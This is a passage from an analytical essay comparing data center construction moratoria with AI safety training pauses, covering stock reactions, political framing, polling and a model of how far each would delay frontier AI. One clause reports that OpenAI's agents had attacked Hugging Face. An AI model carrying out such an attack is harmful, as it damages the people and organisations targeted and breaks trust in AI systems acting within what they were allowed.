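| Amazon | Down 1.6 percent in the morning | Down 2.5 percent during the day |
| Nasdaq 100 | Down 0.8 percent | Down as much as 6.4 percent during the day |

Investors sold chip shares on both days because both kinds of slowdown could reduce chip purchases. The much larger fall in November fits the idea that a construction ban threatens those purchases more directly. A chipmaker cannot sell chips for a data center that never opens, whereas a developer that slows its research may still want chips to serve its customers.

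Shares of the large cloud companies also fell on November 5, but the reason is less clear. *Nasdaq 100 eyes $1.8tn loss as Democratic win sparks AI delay fears* (2026) reports that they had held up the day before on hopes that slower construction would reduce their spending, which was Luria's argument from September applied to a different kind of slowdown. They may have fallen because a cloud company saves money when it chooses to build less but loses sales when the law prevents it from meeting demand. They may also have fallen simply because investors were selling almost everything.

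November 5, like September 14, was a poor test because investors had other reasons to worry. Qualcomm and Arm had issued disappointing forecasts, and Micron had paused plans for a plant in Taiwan because of labor disputes. The Korea Times also reports that investors had worried since late summer about whether neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI compute, could still borrow enough. The cost of insuring the debt of one neocloud, CoreWeave, against default reached a record that day.

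Chip shares rebounded the next morning, with AMD up 8 percent and Nvidia up 5 percent, but Nvidia was still at about $190, well below its price on the day after the September sale. An investor who had sold in September because of the essay and stayed out would have avoided a loss. But the reasons had little to do with pacing, so avoiding the loss does not show that the investor understood the proposal.

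### Why Anthropic's shares rose on November 30

Anthropic's own shares rose on the day Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model. Parekh cites a gain of about 8 percent, to $98.85, in early trading. The shares closed up 15.9 percent at $106.45, according to WPXI.

Investors had not necessarily learned to welcome a safety pause, because attentive ones already knew about the delay from Anthropic's filing of October 26. The 14-day waiting period and the call for federal legislation were more recent, and some buyers may have liked them. The delay also left Anthropic's current business alone. The company could keep selling the models it had already released, and it had $33.24 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026).

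The price of such a new stock also moves a great deal for other reasons. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in the public offering. They opened at $111.50 on November 19, closed that day at around $97 and fell below $83 the following week, so some of the rise on November 30 may have been a recovery from that low. Some investors may also have bought ahead of index funds, which must buy a company's shares when it joins the index they track. Anthropic is due to join the Russell 1000 on December 14 and the Nasdaq 100 on December 21.

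Even if the announcement caused the whole rise, investors may still have expected slower AI development to reduce chip sales. Anthropic buys compute, so, like Alphabet in September, it could be worth more to its shareholders if it spent less on chips.

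## Who gains from treating the two as one?

Several groups can gain when people take a construction moratorium and a safety pause for the same thing. Opponents of both can dismiss them with one argument. Safety advocates and data center campaigners can draw support from each other's followers, and AI companies can gain a reputation for restraint while they keep building. But a speaker who gains from the confusion may be sincerely confused. The best sign that someone is merging the two deliberately is that they distinguish them elsewhere. Only a few public statements meet that standard.

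### One argument against both

In March 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum warned that a moratorium on data centers would amount to waving a "surrender flag" to China. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed, according to Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). Both men were talking about construction. Fox News' *Fetterman slams AI data center moratorium proposal as 'China First'* reports that Fetterman also wrote that the country could "put appropriate guardrails in place" without letting China win, so at that point he distinguished rules for AI from a halt to building.

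He was less careful in May, when he complained that people in his party were "becoming anti-AI and data centers" and that their call for a moratorium was "lunacy". Townhall's *Democrats Are on the Wrong Side of History With AI* (2026) quotes these remarks and presents them as an attack on Democrats' efforts to regulate AI. A reader could easily conclude that anyone who wants safety rules also wants to stop data centers.

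The Washington Free Beacon's editorial *Hey Dario* (2026), published after Amodei's September essay, is a clearer example. It quoted his request to slow the improvement of AI models, then praised Trump for responding with common sense by "rejecting calls for data center moratoria", though Amodei had not called for one. The editors knew what he wanted, since they had just described his proposal correctly, but haste could explain the sentence as well as intent could.

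Trump rarely separates the two. On July 23, he said of data centers that "you can't fight it", suggested that foreign propaganda had influenced some opponents, and said that whoever won the AI race would probably "win, period", according to The Blaze's *'You can't fight it'* (2026). On September 26, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". At a briefing on November 20, he said "Whoever wins SI [superintelligence] wins" and promised to stop American companies from building data centers abroad, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026). He opposes both kinds of slowdown and seems to see data centers and AI models as parts of one race, and nothing suggests that he is merging them to mislead anyone.

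The argument about China applies to both policies, because a rival gains time to catch up whether American companies stop building data centers or stop training models. But a safety pause can be conditional on rivals joining in, and the United States could keep adding chips during the pause.

When a reporter asked Sanders in March whether the moratorium would help China, he said American and Chinese leaders should work together so that nobody creates a technology that could destroy humanity. That is a good defense of an international safety agreement, but his bill would stop American construction whether or not China agreed to anything.

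The argument about jobs applies only to a data center moratorium. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said a moratorium "would limit internet capacity, slow critical services" and eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs. The group has an obvious interest, and a halt to new sites would not close existing ones. Still, a national construction ban would certainly put some builders and electricians out of work, while postponing a training run would not.

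The AI industry's donors do not seem to need people to confuse data center slowdowns with AI safety pauses. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It later set up a separate fund, Building the Future, to support data centers. Neither fund reported new donations for the third quarter of 2026, while funds that support AI safety had become a major force in the midterm campaign.

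### Safety advocates look for allies

Many more people oppose data centers than actively campaign against superintelligence. On March 21, 2026, about 200 people joined a protest in San Francisco that Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* calls the largest AI safety protest in American history. Earlier protests had drawn about 25 people. Six months before the San Francisco protest, hundreds came to a planning meeting about one data center in Howell Township, Michigan (population about 8,000). More than 100 spoke against the data center, and the meeting went on past 2 a.m.

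Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base "may be the only way" for the movement to achieve its goals. Some safety advocates already look to Sanders to provide that base. At the San Francisco protest, the organizer Michaël Trazzi and others said with some excitement that "we have Bernie on our side". In Britain, the campaign group PauseAI had organized a march in February with Pull the Plug, a left-leaning group.

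PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), along with teachers' and actors' unions, Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, praised it as a better path "endorsed by such a broad coalition". The declaration's 34 principles fall under five themes, such as keeping humans in charge and corporate accountability. None of the themes is energy, water or construction, so the broadest alliance that safety groups have built does not depend on opposition to data centers.

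An opposing argument circulated among safety advocates in March 2026, after Sanders announced his bill. The public associates data centers with water and electricity, the argument went, and would assume a construction ban was about those, whatever Sanders intended. That would tie AI safety to the populist left and to environmental claims that many safety advocates consider weak. Opponents could cite the moratorium as proof that AI regulation is left-wing environmentalism in disguise, and every later proposal, including limits on compute, would have to overcome that suspicion. On this view, advocates should talk to legislators about bioweapons and nuclear deterrence, build support in both parties, and work toward a treaty against superintelligence. Those making the argument accepted that a failed bill might still help by making a pause a respectable subject in Washington.

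Some evidence supports this. Almost two-thirds of the speakers in Howell mentioned water, and Understanding AI says campaigners greatly exaggerate how much data centers use. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears AI could destroy humanity, went to the British march and disliked its "generic lefty anti-big-tech" mood. He thought groups should be able to cooperate despite deep disagreements, but did not feel the other side was cooperating with him. The two camps have also backed opposing candidates. In a North Carolina primary in March, a fund led by the safety advocate Brad Carson supported Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat a challenger endorsed by Sanders. The Free Beacon's editorial treated pacing and moratoria as one cause, which is roughly what we would expect if the argument is right.

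But the partisan split has been less severe than the argument suggests. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) reports that six months after Sanders introduced his bill, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon were on the program of a Future of Life Institute assembly with Sanders and the head of the AFL-CIO union federation. Hawley, also a Republican, wants a data center moratorium. Still, the argument won't get its real test unless a construction ban becomes law and angers people, which has not happened.

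An alliance also doesn't require anyone to treat the two policies as one. Trazzi asked only that each company pause if all the others did. "We didn't try to have the largest anti-AI protest possible," he wrote. He wanted to reach Anthropic's staff, who were more likely to support a specific request than a general protest against AI.

Safety advocates who cooperate with AI companies have a further reason for caution. Scott Alexander would like a global pause. If that fails, he wants the leading safety-minded companies to pause together for as long as their lead over other developers allows, and to use that time to make AI safe. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) therefore opposes demands that such companies stop even if their rivals don't. By the same reasoning, a construction halt in the United States alone could do harm, because it might shrink the lead his plan depends on.

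### Data center campaigners take up superintelligence

Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, called for a national data center moratorium in October 2025. Its policy director, Mitch Jones, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that people at first mostly dismissed the idea out of hand. *Data Center Moratorium or Ban* (Bauschard, 2026), a guide for debaters, reports that the group organized a letter to Congress from more than 230 organizations that December. The group's case was about electricity, water and pollution.

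Food & Water Watch now runs two petitions. *Congress: No New Data Centers!* supports the moratorium bill and still bases its case on power bills, water, climate change and disruption to communities. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence* supports the separate bill by Sanders and Casar. It cites scientists who see a greater than 10 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and quotes Altman's warning that "we could lose control of the future to AI". It then accuses the same company leaders of ruining communities with "dirty AI data centers".

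Each petition describes its own bill fairly, so Food & Water Watch evidently knows the difference. It combines the complaints against the companies but keeps the demands separate. Still, a supporter who joined because of a data center near her home could sign the petition for the superintelligence bill, mistakenly believing that the bill would help stop the project.

In November, the group went further with *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026), which names Anthropic and describes advances in AI as a threat to the economy, democracy and the planet. The group published the article under the heading "Data Centers".

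Its partner organization has been frank about the electoral benefit. An October opinion article, Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, urges the party to support both a moratorium and a ban on superintelligence, and calls the issue a "golden opportunity" to "win big in November". This is evidence of a political motive, but the article presents the moratorium and the ban as separate policies.

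Campaigners can reasonably connect the two subjects, because the same companies build the data centers and the models, and residents have little say over either. Bauschard adds that frontier models are trained in large data centers, so a construction moratorium slows AI. But he lists the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter among the calls for a data center moratorium, even though he correctly says that it asked for a pause on training. This looks like an honest mistake. He reasons that because a moratorium would slow AI, people who want to slow AI are asking for a moratorium.

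The bill's sponsors are harder to excuse. In March, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced the construction bill as legislation that "would enact a reasonable pause to the development of AI". In September, his office announced another bill to "immediately pause the development of increasingly powerful AI". He would hardly have needed the second bill if the first already paused development. He may sincerely believe that less construction means slower AI, but the March announcement described a pause in construction as a pause in AI development.

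In *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up*, Hodan Omaar (2026) of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, makes the stronger accusation that the bill's sponsors "started with the moratorium" and then gathered unrelated fears to build support for it. The order of events does not prove this. Sanders was already warning about AI that surpasses human intelligence in 2025, before he wrote the bill. Food & Water Watch did take up superintelligence after it had asked for a moratorium, but in the meantime OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown, which could have changed the group's mind.

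In April, Food & Water Watch's *OpenAI Releases Policy Guide to "Keep People First"* (2026) dismissed the company's promises as "insincere platitudes", but the group's later petition quotes Altman's warnings as evidence of the danger. Distrusting a company's promises while believing its warnings is consistent only if the warnings are against the company's interests. Some critics think they are good for business.

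### Laboratories that slow models and add data centers

Anthropic calls for pacing while it has nearly $520 billion in infrastructure commitments. Sunnucks reports in *Data center diaspora* that the company's share prospectus also discusses data centers around the world, to "reduce concentration risks" in the United States. Calling for pacing while planning to build is not in itself hypocritical, because pacing does not limit construction. But Anthropic can benefit when a headline describes a delay of one training run as a pause on AI.

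The software developer who writes Tech Trenches makes the most detailed charge of marketing. In its October 26 prospectus, Anthropic said it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft. It listed the delay among the risks to investors because safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors and reduce revenue. Five weeks later, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei's essay presented the delay as an example of responsible conduct and added better alignment as a reason. The developer also notes that *When AI builds itself* appeared three days after Anthropic confidentially filed for its share offering.

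The prospectus supports the critics by showing that the news of November 30 was not new, but it also shows that Anthropic did not invent the delay for the essay. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even the blogger believes that Anthropic really moved something. He admits that he cannot prove anyone timed the warnings to help sales. A company that releases models every few weeks and raises money in the same year will publish almost everything close to a launch or a financing, so the timing is weak evidence of whether it means what it writes. The banner asking for donations above Food & Water Watch's November article is equally weak evidence of whether that group does.

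Anthropic says it needed the time for safety work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers. Outsiders cannot check the delay, since only Anthropic knows when training was due to start. Amodei proposes legislation to address that problem, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

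This answer invites another accusation, regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to keep out competitors. David Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, had accused Anthropic of this in 2025. After the September essay, he told the companies to stop on their own if they were worried, and to stop pretending that they needed relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also argued that their motive was partly commercial, because a damaging cyberattack by their models would expose them to lawsuits and because customers prefer reliable products. Even if he is right about the motive, it still gives the companies a reason to make their products safer. Sacks was objecting to the safety proposal itself, and did not confuse pacing with a halt to data centers.

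Tech Trenches explains how Amodei's proposed law could protect Anthropic. Anthropic, which had just raised $81 billion, could afford the required tests, evaluators and waiting period much more easily than a new competitor approaching the frontier. The law would exempt small developers, but not the few that came close to catching up. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is regulatory capture. UA.News reports his view that real capture happens slowly and mostly out of public view, whereas this debate is public and most people are wary of the industry.

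But part of it was not public. In October, *Politico* reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. The draft would have let the government stop a model only by asking a federal judge, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state rules on AI safety. Anthropic soon said it would revise the language on state law, and Amodei's November essay says that states should remain free to adopt stricter rules. The draft is better evidence for the capture charge than the timing of any essay because it shows what the company asked legislators for, though it does not show why Anthropic delayed a training run.

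OpenAI faces a similar question because Brockman helped fund Leading the Future and, in November, signed the statement proposing industry limits on superintelligence. The two positions are compatible if he prefers standards that companies set themselves.

Politicians also use the companies' warnings. Sanders responded to Amodei's first essay by calling for "a PAUSE on advanced AI development", which Amodei opposes, according to Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'*. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, was more exact, saying that Amodei "doesn't go nearly far enough" and making his own demand for a pause on self-improving AI.

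### Do the same people want both?

Most Americans oppose new data centers, and most think AI is developing too fast. Pollsters asked about the two separately, and the answers depend on how the questions were worded.

The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News poll with the *Washington Post* and Ipsos in which more people opposed a data center in their own community than opposed new ones in the country. Gallup found nearly the same level of local opposition in March. In July, the research firm Public First found that only 41 percent opposed a data center within three miles of their homes, but just 24 percent were in favor, so about a third took neither side. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports slightly lower opposition in a poll by the *New York Times* and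 Siena University, which asked voters about "data centers to support artificial intelligence".

The Associated Press-NORC poll covered in Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) asked the broadest question about slowing AI, which concerned the speed of development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people want AI to slow down but very few want it to stop, and most want the United States to develop it faster than China. Support for a pause looks higher in two polls by organizations with a stake or a political leaning. The Future of Life Institute released one with its superintelligence statement, according to Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025). The other, by the progressive firm Data for Progress, asked about the proposal by Sanders and Casar, as Common Dreams reports. These results do not necessarily conflict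 with the CBS poll, since a person can support a temporary pause and oppose a permanent stop.

| Poll | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18, 2026; 1,000 adults | An AI data center in the respondent's area | 71 percent oppose |
| *New York Times*/Siena | Early September 2026; 1,503 likely voters | Construction of data centers for AI in the US | 61 percent oppose, 34 percent support |
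| ABC News/*Washington Post*/Ipsos | October 9–13, 2026; 2,545 adults | New data centers in the US, and in the respondent's community | 66 percent and 72 percent oppose |
| Future of Life Institute | September 29–October 5, 2025; 2,000 adults | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI development | 64 percent support |
| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18, 2026; 2,051 adults | Whether AI development should slow down or stop | Most want it slower; very few want it to stop |
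| Data for Progress | September 2026; more than 1,300 likely voters | A pause until rules exist, and a ban on superintelligence | More than two-thirds agree |
| Associated Press-NORC | Published by October 8, 2026; US adults | The speed of AI development | 64 percent "too fast", 27 percent "about right", 8 percent "too slow" |

None of these published results shows how many people want both fewer data centers and slower AI. If 64 percent of adults think AI is developing too fast and 66 percent oppose new data centers, the two groups add up to 130 percent, so at least 30 percent of adults must belong to both. The overlap can't exceed 64 percent, the size of the smaller group. These limits are approximate because the figures come from two polls, each with its own sampling error.

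In the ABC News poll, one-third of adults saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. Even if all of them opposed new data centers, they would make up only half of the opponents. Distrust of AI was also a minority answer in the *New York Times* poll. When voters named their biggest worry about data centers, 32 percent chose water or the environment, 21 percent chose effects on local communities, and 18 percent expressed a general distrust or dislike of AI.

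Safety advocates cannot count everyone who opposes a data center as a supporter of a safety pause. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes (2026) makes the same point about the November ballot measures on data centers. Landes writes that voters were deciding about permits and costs, and that treating their votes as support for a ban on superintelligence "misrepresents both".

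Party and age only hint at the overlap. Democrats and people under 30 are more likely than Republicans and older people both to oppose a local data center and to worry about AI's speed. Yet 58 percent of Republicans oppose a data center in their community, while only about half think AI is developing too fast. A Quinnipiac poll published on September 29 found that 79 percent of voters put AI safety ahead of innovation, and that majorities in both parties opposed local data centers. If Quinnipiac published how opponents of data centers answered the safety question, readers could measure the overlap directly.

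## How far would each kind of slowdown delay frontier AI?

If the world's AI compute stopped growing for a year, frontier AI would be delayed by roughly four to seven months, according to a simple model of how developers turn compute into better AI. The construction moratoria adopted so far would delay it far less, perhaps by a week. A safety pause can stop new models immediately, but developers may make up some of the lost time afterward because their data centers keep growing during the pause. These estimates depend heavily on the extent to which better algorithms require more compute, which nobody has measured directly.

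### A simple model of delay

The model multiplies three quantities:

effective training compute = installed compute × share used for frontier training × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability developers get from each calculation. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the calculations, efficiency has doubled, which has the same effect as having twice as many chips.

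Suppose installed compute grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective training compute normally grows 7.5-fold. If installed compute stops growing for a year while research continues, effective compute only triples, and developers end the year with 40 percent of what they would otherwise have had. That gap equals about 5.5 months of normal growth. Developers stay that far behind because growth then resumes at the old rate.

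If g is the yearly growth factor for compute and a the one for efficiency, the general formula is:

delay in months = 12 × ln g / (ln g + ln a)

With efficiency growing sixfold a year, the delay falls to about 4 months because compute then accounts for less of the progress.

Developers could shorten the delay by using a larger share of their compute for training. Doubling that share would gain them 12 × ln 2 / (ln g + ln a) months, which is about 4 months in the first case and 3 in the second, so they would end the year about a month behind.

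This remedy soon reaches its limit, since the share cannot exceed 100 percent. OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025, so it could double the compute left for other work only by cutting off its customers. It could more easily move chips from experiments to final training runs, which took less than a tenth of its research compute spending in 2024. But with fewer experiments, it would probably find better algorithms more slowly.

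All of this is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes steady growth and measures delay in effective compute, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

### How fast compute and algorithms improve

The figure of 2.5 for compute comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. It measures growth in the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, but if sales keep growing at that rate, the installed total will eventually grow that fast too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a similar figure, a 2.6-fold rise in compute capacity over a year. The computing power of new chips grew faster in 2023, about sixfold, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though they are not statistically significant.

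Leading developers' compute has grown faster than the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. A stop would interrupt faster growth at these companies, so the model gives a longer delay for them.

Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, collects three similar estimates. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year, and Amodei guessed about fourfold in 2025. The third estimate, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is about threefold, but it is based on the falling price of running models, not the cost of training them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which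 puts many tests on one scale, finds faster progress but is still broadly consistent with earlier work.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, gives a much higher estimate of 16- to 60-fold. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. A reader objected in a comment that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Later models would look very efficient by comparison. The estimate may therefore be a better guide to how fast followers catch up than to how fast the frontier advances.

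The table shows what these inputs imply for a one-year stop in compute growth.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Delay | Recovered by doubling the training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (chips sold worldwide) | 2.8-fold (Epoch AI) | 5.6 months | 4.3 months |
| 2.5-fold | 6-fold | 4.1 months | 3.1 months |
| 2.5-fold | 16-fold (low end of MIRI's range) | 3.0 months | 2.3 months |
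| 4-fold (OpenAI, 2024 and 2025) | 2.8-fold | 6.9 months | 3.4 months |
| 4-fold | 6-fold | 5.2 months | 2.6 months |

### Why a moratorium would not stop compute growth for a year

A moratorium stops permits or construction, so it reduces compute only after a delay. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI. If a government blocked new projects from 2027 but let existing ones continue, most of the lost capacity would be what was due around 2029. The federal moratorium bill would also stop projects partway through construction, including ones like Meta's Hyperion, which is on track to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than twice the size of today's largest data center, xAI's Colossus 2.

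The timing could also mislead people about what a moratorium had achieved. In a collection of posts headed *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI expected no data center to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when growth would return to its earlier trend. A campaigner who saw the size of the largest data center level off in early 2027 might credit the moratoria, although the pause in growth was already visible in construction schedules.

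Companies can also put better chips in existing buildings. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its compute roughly quadrupled, so it got about a third more computing from each gigawatt every year. If the whole industry could sustain that gain without new buildings, a one-year construction halt would delay frontier AI by 3.7 months instead of 5.5. The gain could be larger at sites with very old chips, but it would disappear if regulators treated new chips as a banned upgrade, as they might under the federal bill.

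Companies might build faster than usual after a moratorium ended, because they could spend the halt buying land, ordering electrical transformers and signing power contracts, and chip factories could keep producing. The model leaves out this catch-up building, so it overstates the lasting delay if such building is possible. But chipmakers that doubted they could sell their products might postpone new factories, and compute would then grow more slowly even after the halt.

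The moratoria in force are far smaller than a full stop. If they cut a year's new compute by about 6 percent, in line with SemiAnalysis's count for 2027, the model gives a delay of about one week. That count omits the Texas halt, which could change the answer considerably. If UBS's higher figure for 2028, around 30 percent of American capacity, applied to new compute worldwide, the delay would be a little over a month.

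### When construction moves elsewhere

Leakage happens when restricted building or development moves to places where the restriction does not apply. The usual example is Singapore, which paused new data center development between 2019 and 2022 because of concerns about energy and land, but construction in the region continued. Purser writes in Asterisk that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have together committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. She expects an American moratorium to have the same result, and points to the Middle East, where data center capacity is projected to grow from 1 to 3.3 gigawatts within five years.

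Singapore's pause shows that companies can build in neighboring countries instead, but not how much of that construction the pause caused. Demand was growing across Southeast Asia, so some of those data centers would have been built anyway. Singapore is also small, and its neighbors are close enough to serve its users. The United States has far more capacity to replace, and the 2.3 gigawatts that the Middle East is due to add in five years is only 6 percent of the capacity that SemiAnalysis forecasts will open in 2027 alone.

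Companies have a strong reason to move. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5 percent of its total value. It concludes that how soon a site can get power matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. A company facing a halt of unknown length might therefore accept higher electricity prices elsewhere.

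Leakage is even easier within the United States because one willing county can host an enormous project. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) quotes a Gartner analyst who mentions a planned site in Louisiana that would use 5 gigawatts. That is more than twice the capacity SemiAnalysis expected all the moratoria it counted to delay.

If half of the compute blocked by a one-year halt opened elsewhere on time, the modeled delay would fall from 5.5 months to about 2. Whether the chips are in Ohio or Malaysia makes little difference to frontier AI if the same developers can rent them. Trump's promised ban on building abroad or the moratorium bill's export ban could prevent that, but neither would stop a foreign developer that already has its own chips.

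Developers can also get more compute without new data centers by taking it from other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. They could outbid smaller companies for the rest. If they doubled their share while the world total stayed flat, they would gain as much compute as they normally add in six months at fourfold growth a year. The leading developers could therefore keep increasing their compute for some time during a construction halt, while others lost access to chips.

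### If better algorithms also need more compute

The simple model assumes that algorithms keep improving at full speed while compute stands still. That may be wrong, because researchers test new algorithms by running experiments, which use chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is the most direct study of this problem. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes 50% of the time.

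Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first equation, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. The second describes how fast A improves. More experiment compute E speeds this up, and λ measures by how much. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. This second equation does not include human researchers.

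Over time, these equations make efficiency grow in proportion to the growth in experimental compute. Time horizons and total research compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues conclude from this that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of time horizons. In the simple model, the same cut would slow progress by only about 23 percent.

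By the same reasoning, a year without compute growth would delay progress by close to a year instead of 5.5 months. The delay would probably be somewhat shorter, because the equations describe the long run. With E held constant, the second equation still gives some improvement, though at a falling rate, as researchers keep learning from the experiments they can run.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of their theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same algorithms across models trained with different amounts of compute. The theory predicts a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. A shared slope explained about 91 percent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between model families and tests, and 95 percent after a correction for how efficiently the developers had divided compute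 between model size and training data. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but the test could not measure whether compute drives the discovery of better algorithms, because the algorithms did not change within each family.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's forecast of its spending on compute up to 2030. OpenAI expects compute to grow at about its old rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. An AI system that completes one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because they come later, after more of the growth has happened at the slower rate.

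Two checks moved these results in different directions:

- The line in the test flattened slightly for the largest models. If returns to compute really do diminish, the delays get longer, and one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability come seven years late instead of two.
- When the team added human researchers to the second equation, halving compute growth slowed time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50. But the added term allows people to substitute for compute at a rate that the team took from other estimates, not from an experiment.

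The crucial assumption is that compute, not research labor, limits the discovery of algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues adopted it mainly because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple, and they acknowledge that it rules out AI progress that accelerates through better software alone. If AI agents can do much of the research, labor becomes nearly as easy to copy as software, and the assumption could fail badly. Tom Davidson takes the opposing view in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. He considers a shortage of compute one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could rapidly improve its own algorithms, but does not find it convincing.

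Settling the dispute would require giving comparable research teams different amounts of compute and measuring how much more slowly the teams with less compute found improvements. Until then, the two models are best read as a range, with a year without compute growth delaying frontier AI by between about 4 months and nearly 12.

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, which counts somewhat against the upper end. If progress were strictly proportional to compute growth, Anthropic's compute growth would have had to rise from fourfold to sixteenfold a year, and there is no evidence that it did. The extra speed more likely came from AI systems helping with the research. But this is one company over one year, and those AI systems also run on compute.

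A different kind of evidence supports the view that compute matters. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and all of them together saved less than 90 percent.

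The large gains came from two changes that help more as models get bigger. One was replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. The other change was a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the compute levels of 2023 and attribute 88 percent of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to these two changes.

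Part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress may therefore come from growth in compute, which let developers benefit more and more from a few inventions. If compute stopped growing, this source of gains would stop too. But the experiments used tiny models, the largest with 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so applying the results to frontier models is a very large extrapolation.

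Researchers would also adapt to a shortage. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise finds that the most important advances tend to depend on large amounts of compute, but it identifies others that help models of every size. It predicts that researchers will concentrate on the latter if hardware stops growing. A long construction halt might therefore change which algorithms researchers look for, and they might later make up some of the progress lost early on.

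### Compute growth may slow anyway

In several forecasts, compute growth slows within a few years even if no government intervenes. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that each further increase takes longer to arrange as projects get bigger. A developer can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but hundreds of thousands often require a new data center, which takes one to two years.

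Money is another limit. Once OpenAI and Anthropic can no longer take a larger share of the world's compute, their growth will depend on how fast the total grows. To keep their compute growing fourfold a year, the industry would then have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

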